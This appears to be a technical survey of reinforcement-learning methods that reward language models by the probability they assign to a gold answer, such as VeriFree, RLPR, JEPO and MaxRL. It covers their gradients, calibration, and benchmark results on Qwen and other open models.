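# Using a language model's confidence in the right answer as an optimization target

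## What it means to optimize confidence in a known answer

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token in a sentence gives a probability for the whole sentence, even if the model didn't write it. Datasets for training and testing models often pair each question with a gold answer, a reference answer treated as correct. A growing number of methods change the model, or something it reads, to make the gold answer more probable.

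The appeal is mostly practical, because the probability of a reference answer can be computed in any subject where someone has written one. A short program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but free-form answers in law, medicine or chemistry are much harder to check automatically. Assigning a higher probability to the right answer does not necessarily mean that a model has become better at the subject. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026.

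### The probability of a fixed text

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as a product over its $T$ tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the answer tokens before it. To score a gold answer, one feeds the model the question followed by the answer and reads off the probability it assigns to each answer token, without having the model generate anything.

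The gold-answer likelihood is the probability that the model produces the exact text of the known answer. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token, conditional on the tokens before it. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, which give a likelihood of 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.0063. If the first probability were 0.05 and the other two stayed the same, the likelihood would be five times as high, at 0.0315. A low first probability does not necessarily mean the model would answer incorrectly, since it may simply give a synonym a higher probability.

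Products of many numbers below one shrink quickly, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −4.605 − 0.357 − 0.105 = −5.067, or −1.689 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is about 5.4 here. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, and a perplexity of 5.4 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 5.4 tokens at every step.

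### Reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

Current models usually write a reasoning trace, a passage of working, before the final answer. Raw training data rarely contains such working, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out, so a model has little to copy. Reinforcement learning gets round the gap. The policy, which is the model in training seen as a rule for choosing the next token, produces a trace $z$ and an answer $y$ of its own. A verifier, a program or second model that judges answers, compares $y$ with the gold answer $y^*$ and issues a binary reward: 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then moves the model's weights $\theta$ along the policy gradient:

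$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big]$$

$J$ is the average reward, $R$ the reward for one attempt, and $b$ a baseline, commonly the mean reward over several attempts at the same question. The gradient on the right is the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes that attempt more probable, and $R - b$ scales the update and sets its sign. If the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, whether or not the reasoning step it belongs to is sound. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

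*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps this setup but removes the check on whether the model's answer is correct. Its method, VeriFree, samples only the trace, appends the gold answer, and uses the probability of that answer, $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$, as the reward. Computing this takes a single pass of the network over the gold answer. Eight traces that would all have led to wrong answers can now receive eight different scores, so the model can still learn from the question. The policy is also the scorer, the model whose probabilities supply the reward. The reward therefore depends on the weights being trained, which adds a second term to the gradient that trains the model directly on the gold answer. A frozen copy of the policy could do the scoring instead. Other designs reward the logarithm of the probability, or an average over tokens.

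### Where the likelihood can be raised

The likelihood of a gold answer depends on the model's weights and on all the text that precedes the answer. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, changes only the weights. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use it as a baseline, training the model to predict the gold answer directly from the question, without reasoning. VeriFree changes the weights too, but it also steers the model's reasoning toward traces after which the gold answer is probable.

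Rewording a prompt can greatly change the probability a model assigns to an answer, even when the model's weights stay fixed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, holding each model's own answer constant and varying the text before it. After a bare question, the answer's length-adjusted probability averaged 0.149. It averaged 0.732 after the original prompt, which had elicited the answer by asking for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Prompt-search methods look for prompts that raise the probability of the gold answer in this way.

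Retrieved documents are another part of the context. *IG-Search* (2026) trains a model that searches as it reasons, and rewards each search step by how much the retrieved documents raise the log-probability of the gold answer. The baseline is the log-probability with documents from randomly chosen searches on other questions, so a step gets no reward just for adding text.

Self-distillation trains a model (the student) to imitate a copy of itself (the teacher) that has extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher gets the reference solution along with the problem. This solution is privileged information, meaning that it is available to the teacher during training but never to the student. The student writes an attempt from the problem alone. At each token of that attempt, both copies produce a distribution over the next token, and the student learns from the teacher's.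 The connection to gold-answer likelihood is looser because the gold answer is part of the teacher's input, not the text whose probability is optimized. The student learns to prefer steps that are likely under a model that already has the solution.

### Calibration

Confidence can rise without becoming more trustworthy. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated or implied probabilities and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. The usual summary number is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

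$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right, then answers 100 more with confidence 0.6 and gets 40 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.2, so the ECE is their average, 0.1. ECE depends on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can also push it toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, a loophole that proper scoring rules close.

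Guo and colleagues also found an early case in which this measure conflicted with accuracy. Image classifiers learn by maximizing the log-probability of the correct label, which is the same idea with a one-word answer. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, it can still improve that score by becoming more confident. In a 110-layer network, test error fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training when the log-probability of the correct labels on test images was getting worse and the network's probabilities were becoming less reliable.

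Calibration compares a model's confidence in its own answer with whether that answer is right. The gold-answer likelihood instead measures the model's confidence in the reference answer, which is often not the answer it would have given. These two confidences can differ widely. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer instead of the model's own, the average score fell by 0.458 under the prompt that had produced the model's answer, but changed by only 0.048 after a bare question.

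### Confidence without a gold answer

A separate line of work rewards a model for confidence in whatever it produces. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both lines and distinguishes between rewards that come from the model alone and rewards that use a stored reference. Entropy minimization uses the first kind. It rewards low entropy in the next-token distribution, $-\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$ over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. One version rewards the log-probability of the text the model has sampled. Its formula is nearly the same as that of a log-probability reward for the gold answer, with the sampled text $y$ in place of the gold answer $y^*$. Majority voting samples several answers, treats the most common one as the gold answer, and gives a reward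 of 1 to every attempt that matches it.

These rewards work for a while. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the early gains and what comes after. Let $p$ be the probability that the model currently gives to its majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to where it was before the update. The best the model can do on the majority-voting reward is then to move to

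$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.92. Actual training steps raise it by less, but repeated steps move it toward 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. The formula doesn't depend on correctness, so training entrenches the model's majority answer whether it is right or wrong.

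Experiments by He et al. fit this account. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. At first the model matched or beat one trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They also tuned four training settings across five rewards of this kind. Nearly every run eventually degraded, the most stable after roughly 1,000 steps. In 25 separate runs, each on a single problem with an entropy reward, training changed whether the model's top answer was correct in only 3. In the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. However, the model did not collapse when trained on datasets of 128 problems or fewer.

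Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the cause in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Three Qwen3 models trained on majority-vote answers also improved and then collapsed, but masking the problems where the majority was wrong kept training stable. Identifying those problems required the true answers. A gold answer supplies that outside information from the start, since the string whose probability training raises does not depend on the model's own answers.

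### Stated confidence and verdicts

A model can also put its confidence into words, as in "I am 80% sure". That number is generated text, and it can differ from the confidence implied by the token probabilities. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence can also be poor at separating right from wrong answers that the model didn't write. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and had them write only the probability that it was correct. On average, the reference answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it got less. Training a model to write higher numbers beside gold answers would therefore be different from training it to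 give those answers higher probability.

A verifier's verdict is closer to the target, because it usually relies on the same gold answer. But a verifier checks the answer the model produced and can accept any equivalent form, such as 1.6 when the gold answer is 8/5. The gold-answer likelihood counts only the stored string, so probability on "1.6" adds nothing to the score. Verifiers built from hand-written rules rarely work outside mathematics and code, and Yu and colleagues show an example in which both rules and a verifier model reject two correct answers because of their phrasing. A verifier model also takes up memory during training, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

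### The case for the target

The argument for raising the gold-answer likelihood rests on four premises.

1. The gold answer is right, and its wording fairly represents right answers. Zhou and colleagues assume a strict version of this when they derive their reward from the verifier's: exactly one string is correct. A looser version allows many correct strings, provided that whatever makes the stored one more probable does the same for the rest.

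2. Text that raises the likelihood of the gold answer is better reasoning or better context. Yu and colleagues say so outright, taking the probability of a correct answer as the model's own evaluation of how well the reasoning leads there. The rival possibility is a shortcut, a way of raising the reward that does not depend on solving the task, such as a trace that merely sets up the right format or vocabulary.

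3. That link survives optimization. Among traces, prompts or documents that nobody has selected, the better ones may well be those that make the gold answer more probable. Training picks out the highest scorers and produces more like them, so the link has to hold among texts that exist because they score well. Where the policy is also the scorer, it has to hold while the scorer changes too.

4. The gain remains when no gold answer is at hand. In training, the gold answer sits after the trace, inside the reward calculation or in front of the teacher. In use, the model has to produce an answer itself, from a question it has not seen before. Leakage breaks this premise: the gold answer, or knowledge of it, reaches the scored text by a route that will not exist in use, as when a teacher's hints give away a result that the student could not have worked out.

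## Probability, log-probability and token averages as rewards

Every reward in this section scores a reasoning trace by the probability the model assigns to the gold answer after that trace. The rewards differ in how they combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens into one number. That choice determines which traces training reinforces, how strongly, and whether the model can learn anything from long answers.

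Let $c_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th token of the gold answer $y^*$, after the question $x$, the trace $z$ and the earlier answer tokens. A reward is then a function $R(z) = f(c_1, \dots, c_T)$, and training maximizes its average $J$ over the traces the policy writes. When the policy is also the scorer, the gradient has two terms, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues show in a short proof:

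$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\underbrace{R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{trace term}} + \underbrace{\nabla R(z)}_{\text{answer term}}\big]$$

The trace term is the usual policy gradient, applied only to the trace. Because the probabilities of all traces sum to one, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ averages to zero. Subtracting a baseline from $R(z)$ in this term therefore reduces noise without changing the average update. The answer term trains the model to give the gold answer a higher probability after the trace it has just written. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, write it out token by token:

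$$\nabla R(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i}\, c_i\, \nabla \log c_i$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the gold answer moves the model's parameters along $\nabla \log c_i$ for every token. The answer term does the same, but multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that depends on the reward. If a frozen copy of the model does the scoring, $R$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so the answer term disappears.

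### The probability reward

Suppose a verifier accepts only the exact text of the gold answer. After a given trace, the model's sampled answer earns 1 if it matches that text and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Every wrong answer drops out of the sum, which leaves the probability of the gold answer. Maximizing VeriFree's reward is therefore the same as maximizing the success rate under exact matching. Here $f$ is the product of the $c_i$, and the weight on each gold token turns out to be that same product:

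$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\big]$$

The probability reward is also less noisy than the binary one. If the gold answer has a probability of 0.3 after some trace, a sampled answer gets a reward of 1 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest, so the reward's variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The probability reward for the same trace is always 0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the gradient. The variance of the verifier-based gradient comes partly from the choice of trace and partly from the choice of answer, and only the part from the trace remains in VeriFree. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, prove the same for groups of traces with a baseline.

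In training, VeriFree samples eight traces per question and, for each trace, uses the mean reward of the other seven as the baseline. This baseline applies only to the trace term because the answer term doesn't average to zero, so each gold answer is still weighted by its full probability. Attaching the gold answer to the trace is also difficult in practice, because tokenizers can split the same characters differently depending on what follows, and the model may score a sequence of tokens it would never have produced. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by cutting the trace just before the closing bracket of the tag that opens the answer, where the split is always the same.

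The probability reward is no longer equivalent to a verifier's reward when several strings are correct. A verifier that accepts any string in a set $\mathcal{A}$ has the expected reward $\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$, and Tang and colleagues note that listing the whole set is usually impractical. The two rewards can then rank traces in opposite orders. For example, if the gold answer is 8/5, the model might give "8/5" a probability of 0.6 and "1.6" a probability of 0.1 after one trace, but 0.2 and 0.75 after another. The second trace leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and the first only 70%, but the probability reward is three times as high for the first.

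### The log-probability reward

Taking the logarithm turns $f$ into the sum of the $\log c_i$. The derivative of $\log c_i$ is $1/c_i$, which cancels the $c_i$ in the answer term, so every gold token gets a weight of exactly 1:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The trace term reinforces traces that make the gold answer more probable than the baseline. The answer term is ordinary supervised training on the gold answer, with the sampled trace inserted before it. Without a trace, only the answer term remains and the method reduces to supervised fine-tuning.

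The logarithm also changes how much an improvement adds to the reward. Raising the gold answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.30 to the log-probability reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.59. The same improvements add 0.009 and 0.4 to the probability reward. The logarithm thus provides a strong signal on questions that the model almost never gets right. However, a single bad trace can dominate an update, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.0001 subtracts 9.1.

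Zhou and colleagues object to the constant weight on the answer term. Suppose the gold answer is 6, but the model ends its trace by concluding that 7 apples are left. The answer term still trains the model at full strength to write "6" after that trace, which teaches it to disregard its own reasoning. VeriFree instead weights the term by the probability of "6" after the trace, which would be close to zero. The objection holds for the formula, but implementations can scale the answer term. Tang and colleagues found that coefficients between 0 and 0.01 tended to work for short answers, where this kind of contradiction is easiest to picture, but they needed a coefficient of about 1 for longer answers.

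### JEPO's group reward

A model can reach the same answer by many traces. The probability that it produces the gold answer at all is the average over them, $p = \mathbb{E}_z[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)]$. Supervised training on answers would maximize $\log p$, but the log-probability reward averages the logarithms instead. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average, and the logarithm is concave, so

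$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] = \log p$$

Suppose a model writes one of two traces with equal probability, and the gold answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The model's success rate is 0.5, and $\log 0.5 = -0.693$. The average of the two log-probabilities is −1.204, the logarithm of 0.3. If a second model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.4 after every trace, its average is −0.916. The single-trace reward therefore ranks the second model higher, although its success rate is lower.

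The gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model's distribution over traces and the same distribution reweighted by the probability of the gold answer after each trace. In the example, the model writes the traces in proportions 0.5 and 0.5, reweighting changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, and the divergence is 0.511. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same bound to predicting the next token of ordinary text, notes that the gap closes only if the probability of the answer is the same after every trace. This happens when the model ignores its trace or always writes the same one.

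JEPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, narrows the gap by averaging the probabilities of $n$ traces before taking the logarithm:

$$R(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)\Big)$$

The expected value of this reward rises with $n$ and approaches $\log p$. For the model with traces at 0.9 and 0.1, it is −1.204 with one trace, −0.949 with two and −0.801 with four. Tang and colleagues use four traces in their main experiments.

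The whole group shares this reward, so each trace needs its own baseline. JEPO subtracts the same quantity computed without that trace. A trace gets credit for how much it raises the group's average, and the credit can be large if the other traces are poor. In a group of four, adding a trace with a probability of zero multiplies the mean of the other three by 3/4, so the penalty for a bad trace is at most $\log(4/3) \approx 0.29$, whereas the single-trace reward has no lower limit.

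Averaging first also changes the answer term. Differentiating the logarithm of the mean gives each trace a weight of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_i)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_j)}$$

If four traces give the gold answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the strong trace gets 73% of the weight in supervised training and each weak one gets 9%. This partly answers the apples objection, but the weights always sum to 1, so the model still trains on the gold answer at full strength even if all four traces contradict it.

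### Averages over tokens

Yu and colleagues object to the product because one improbable token can ruin it. Their method, RLPR, uses a token-average reward, the mean of the token probabilities:

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i, \qquad \hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

The baseline $r'$ is the same mean computed without a reasoning trace. Subtracting it should remove the part of the score that comes from the answer being easy to predict from the question alone, for example because of stock phrasing, and leave the contribution of the reasoning. Clipping then sets negative results to zero. If $r'$ is 0.5 and three traces score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, their rewards are 0.10, 0 and 0.

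Most of the effect comes from the clipping, because $r'$ is the same for every trace on a question and comparing traces within a group would cancel it anyway. *NOVER* (2025), which describes another method without a verifier, omits the subtraction for this reason. With clipping, a trace that is slightly worse than no reasoning gets the same reward as one that is far worse, and a question on which all traces are worse than no reasoning provides no signal.

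RLPR also lacks an effective answer term. Its update multiplies the reward by the gradient for the whole response, including the answer the model sampled. But the reward depends only on the trace, so the updates to the sampled answer average out to zero.

Wang and colleagues put these rewards in one framework, Native Reasoning Training (NRT), and add other ways to combine the token probabilities, such as the geometric mean and weighted sums. The geometric mean is the $T$-th root of the product of these probabilities. The weighted sums give more weight to tokens the model found hard, meaning those with a low probability $c_{i,\text{base}}$ when the trace is empty. The weight $w_i$ is proportional to $1/c_{i,\text{base}}$ in one version and to $-\log c_{i,\text{base}}$ in another. As in RLPR, NRT subtracts the score of an empty trace and sets negative results to zero. It then rescales the rewards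 in each group to have mean zero and standard deviation one.

| Reward | Score of a trace | Weight on gold token $i$ in the answer term |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_j c_j$ | $\prod_j c_j$ |
| Log-probability | $\sum_j \log c_j$ | $1$ |
| Token average | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j c_j$ | $\frac{1}{T}\,c_i$ |
| Geometric mean | $\big(\prod_j c_j\big)^{1/T}$ | $\frac{1}{T}\big(\prod_j c_j\big)^{1/T}$ |
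| Weighted sum | $\sum_j w_j c_j$ | $w_i\,c_i$ |

Under the token average, the weight on a gold token is proportional to its current probability $c_i$, so the answer term trains the model most strongly on tokens it already predicts well. Multiplying each token's term by $1/c_{i,\text{base}}$ cancels this tendency by changing the weight to $c_i/c_{i,\text{base}}$, the factor by which the trace has raised the token's probability. Wang and colleagues also argue that the token average can reward empty or trivial traces, because easy tokens make up most of the score, and link this to a collapse in the reasoning of models trained with it.

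### Short and long answers

The table below compares the rewards on the earlier three-token example, where the token probabilities are (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) after one trace and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) after another. It gives each trace's score under each reward, assuming that an empty trace would produce the first set of probabilities. It then repeats the comparison for a 300-token answer in which one token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 and the other 299 stay at 0.9.

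| Reward | 3 tokens, hard token at 0.01 | 3 tokens, hard token at 0.05 | 300 tokens, hard token at 0.01 | 300 tokens, hard token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | −36.11 | −34.50 |
| Token average | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.8970 | 0.8972 |
| Geometric mean | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Weighted sum, $1/c_{\text{base}}$ | 3 | 7 | 300 | 304 |
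| Weighted sum, $-\log c_{\text{base}}$ | 0.391 | 0.575 | 28.40 | 28.58 |

For the short answer, the product grows fivefold and the mean grows by only 2.5%. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the product is too sensitive. But if training only subtracts a baseline, as VeriFree does, the difference between the rewards matters, and it is 0.0252 for the product and 0.0133 for the mean. The logarithm separates these two traces much more strongly, with a difference of 1.61.

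Whether a reward should separate them depends on why the first token was improbable, which the probabilities alone don't show. If the model would have used a synonym, the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 means little, and the reward should discount it, as the token average does. But if the token expresses the result of the reasoning, the rise is the trace's main contribution, and the reward should emphasize it, as the weighted sums do.

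The token average can also rank the traces for a question differently from the product. The logarithm and the geometric mean always give the same order as the product, because they rise whenever it does. Suppose a third trace leaves the hard token at 0.01 but raises the second token from 0.7 to 0.8. Its product is 0.0072, well below the 0.0315 of the trace that raised the hard token's probability, but its mean is 0.57, higher than that trace's 0.55. Both weighted sums rank these two traces in the same order as the product here.

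On the 300-token answer, the probability reward is too small for the model to learn from. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say the same of any answer whose exact text is very improbable. Zhou and colleagues' training data reflects this problem, since they kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can rescale tiny rewards in the trace term. However, the product of token probabilities over a long answer often differs by orders of magnitude between traces, so one trace then gets nearly all the positive weight.

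The log-probability reward still rises by 1.61 whatever the answer's length, but its size and its spread across traces grow with length. To handle this, Tang and colleagues divide each trace's advantage (its reward minus the baseline) by the group's standard deviation and limit the result to between −1 and 1.

Another option is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, $T$. For single traces, this only changes how much each question counts relative to the others. In JEPO's group reward, it has a larger effect because it replaces each probability with its $T$-th root before averaging, which gives good and bad traces nearly the same value. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did not work well on mathematical proofs with this change.

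The token average stays in a reasonable range for long answers, but the hard token barely affects it. In a 300-token answer, a trace that raises the probability of each of the other 299 tokens by 0.001 gains about seven times as much as one that raises the hard token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05. With log-probabilities, raising the hard token still gains more, 1.61 compared with 0.33.

One token with a probability near zero collapses the geometric mean only when the answer is short. If two tokens are certain and a third has a probability of one in a million, the geometric mean is 0.01. With 299 certain tokens and the same improbable one, it is 0.955. Wang and colleagues write that one such token collapses the whole reward, but the gold answers in their training data averaged 416 tokens. Any advantage of the geometric mean there must therefore come from its better ordering of traces, together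 with the rescaling within each group.

### Ranking traces by perplexity

The method in *NOVER* discards the size of the differences altogether. It starts from the perplexity of the gold answer, with an adjustment for the number of tokens in the trace, $|z|$:

$$P(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_i \log c_i}{T \cdot N(z)}\right), \qquad N(z) = \max(1,\, 1 + \log |z|)$$

The probabilities come from a slowly updated copy of the policy. Training sorts the $n$ correctly formatted traces in a group from lowest to highest perplexity and assigns rewards by rank. For questions with an objectively correct answer, the first-ranked trace gets 1 and the others get 0. For open-ended tasks, a trace of rank $k$ gets $(n - k + 1)/n$, so eight traces receive 1, 0.875 and so on down to 0.125. Long answers therefore produce rewards of the same size as short ones. However, eight almost identical traces get the same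 spread of rewards as eight with real differences, so the model will learn some noise from them.

This ranking would match that of the probability reward if not for the factor $N(z)$, which favors longer traces. $N(z)$ is about 5.6 for a trace of 100 tokens and 7.9 for one of 1,000, so the longer trace can rank above the shorter one even if its average negative log-probability per answer token is 41% higher. A separate efficiency reward counters this by scoring each trace on the share of the other traces that are both longer and higher in perplexity.

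### From the binary reward to the log-likelihood

The probability reward and JEPO both depend on $p$, the model's overall chance of producing the gold answer. One maximizes the average of $p$ over questions, and the other approaches the average of $\log p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two with a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. The first term of the series for the log-likelihood is $-(1-p) = p - 1$, which has the same gradient as $p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a binary reward therefore optimizes only this term. The later terms reward the model for getting at least one of two attempts right, at least one of three, and so on.

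Cutting the series off after $K$ terms and differentiating shows what the later terms contribute:

$$\nabla J_K = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-p)^{k-1}\Big)\nabla p = \frac{1 - (1-p)^K}{p}\,\nabla p$$

With one term, every question has a weight of 1. With eight terms, a question the model gets right half the time has a weight of 2.0, and one it gets right 1% of the time has a weight of 7.7. With infinitely many terms, the weight is $1/p$, which is 2 and 100 for the same two questions. All of these objectives reach their maximum at $p = 1$, but adding terms shifts more of the training toward hard questions.

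With the exact log-likelihood, the factor multiplies the whole gradient for a question, so it doesn't change the relative weight of traces on that question. The single-trace log-probability reward takes the logarithm of each trace's score separately, so it also changes their relative weight.

The method, called MaxRL, makes a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. Both sample $N$ attempts at a question and add up the gradients of the successful ones, but ordinary reinforcement learning divides the sum by $N$, while MaxRL divides it by the number of successes. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its gradient gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/8. The paper proves that, on average, the result equals the gradient of the series cut off after $N$ terms. Extra attempts therefore bring the objective closer to the log-likelihood, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they only reduce noise.

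MaxRL still uses a verifier, so any correct wording can count as a success. As with any binary reward, a question with no successful attempts contributes nothing to training. JEPO approaches $\log p$ using the probabilities of the gold answer, so it can learn from such a question, but it credits only that answer's wording.

The log-likelihood may not be the best objective. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, generalizes the weight on a question to $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ is ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma = 1$ is maximum likelihood. When one attempt in eight succeeds, the gradient from the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.125 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.39 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 1 at $\gamma = 1$ and 4.5 at $\gamma = 2$. A larger weight makes more use of a rare success but also amplifies the noise in a gradient that comes from a single trace. Zheng concludes, from theory alone, that the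 best $\gamma$ depends on how noisy the gradients are, how readily training improves performance on each question, and whether the evaluation counts single attempts or the best of several.

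## How well these rewards pick out and teach correct answers

The case for raising the gold answer's likelihood assumes that the gold wording fairly represents right answers, and that a trace which makes it more probable contains better reasoning. Researchers can test this by checking whether the reward ranks correct responses above wrong ones, or by training a model on the reward and measuring how many more questions it gets right. Most of the evidence comes from training Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba.

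### Ranking correct responses

Yu and colleagues ran the ranking test on 100 questions, 50 from WebInstruct (general subjects) and 50 from DeepScale (mathematics). An existing reasoning model wrote eight responses to each question, and people marked them correct or wrong. Every question had at least one correct and one wrong response. Each method then scored the responses, and they measured its ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response to a question scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

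| Method | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Trained verifier | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Token-average reward | about 0.90 | about 0.94 or higher |

The 0.90 figure comes from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in training rewards. The last figure for mathematics follows from Yu and colleagues' statement that their reward beat the trained verifier by at least 2%.

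For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, AUC is the average of the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. If the rule-based verifier rejected every wrong answer to the general questions, its AUC of 0.61 would mean that it accepted only 22% of the correct ones. The token-average reward therefore helps most where rules fail to recognize correct answers, and it has little room to improve on the rules in mathematics.

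Even a scorer with 0.5 billion parameters beat the trained verifier on both datasets. A likely reason is that a trace usually states its conclusion before the final answer, so the scorer mostly has to recognize whether that conclusion matches the gold answer, which is much easier than solving the problem. The reward had almost no correlation with response length (−0.060 on average), so it was not favoring longer responses.

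These results support the second premise for questions that the model sometimes gets right. They can't test it on questions where all eight responses are wrong, because AUC needs at least one correct response. But a probability reward is supposed to have an advantage over a binary one on those questions. The responses also came from a model that had not been trained on this reward. Gupta and Joshi warn that accuracy on a fixed set of responses predicts training results only loosely. In one study they review, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate verifier improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

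### Training on the token average

Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 difficult non-mathematics questions from WebInstruct. They compared their method, RLPR, with a binary reward from a rule-based verifier on three models. The table shows average accuracy on four general benchmarks: the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA; TheoremQA, which involves applying theorems to science problems; and held-out questions from WebInstruct.

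| Starting model | Binary reward | Trained verifier | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | – | – | 48.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.4 | – | – | 33.8 |

Before training, the Qwen model scored 44.9, so the choice of reward accounts for only a small part of its improvement. RLPR's 1.4-point lead over the binary reward on Qwen and Gemma is also small for benchmarks of this size. A single score near 55% on the 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions used has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

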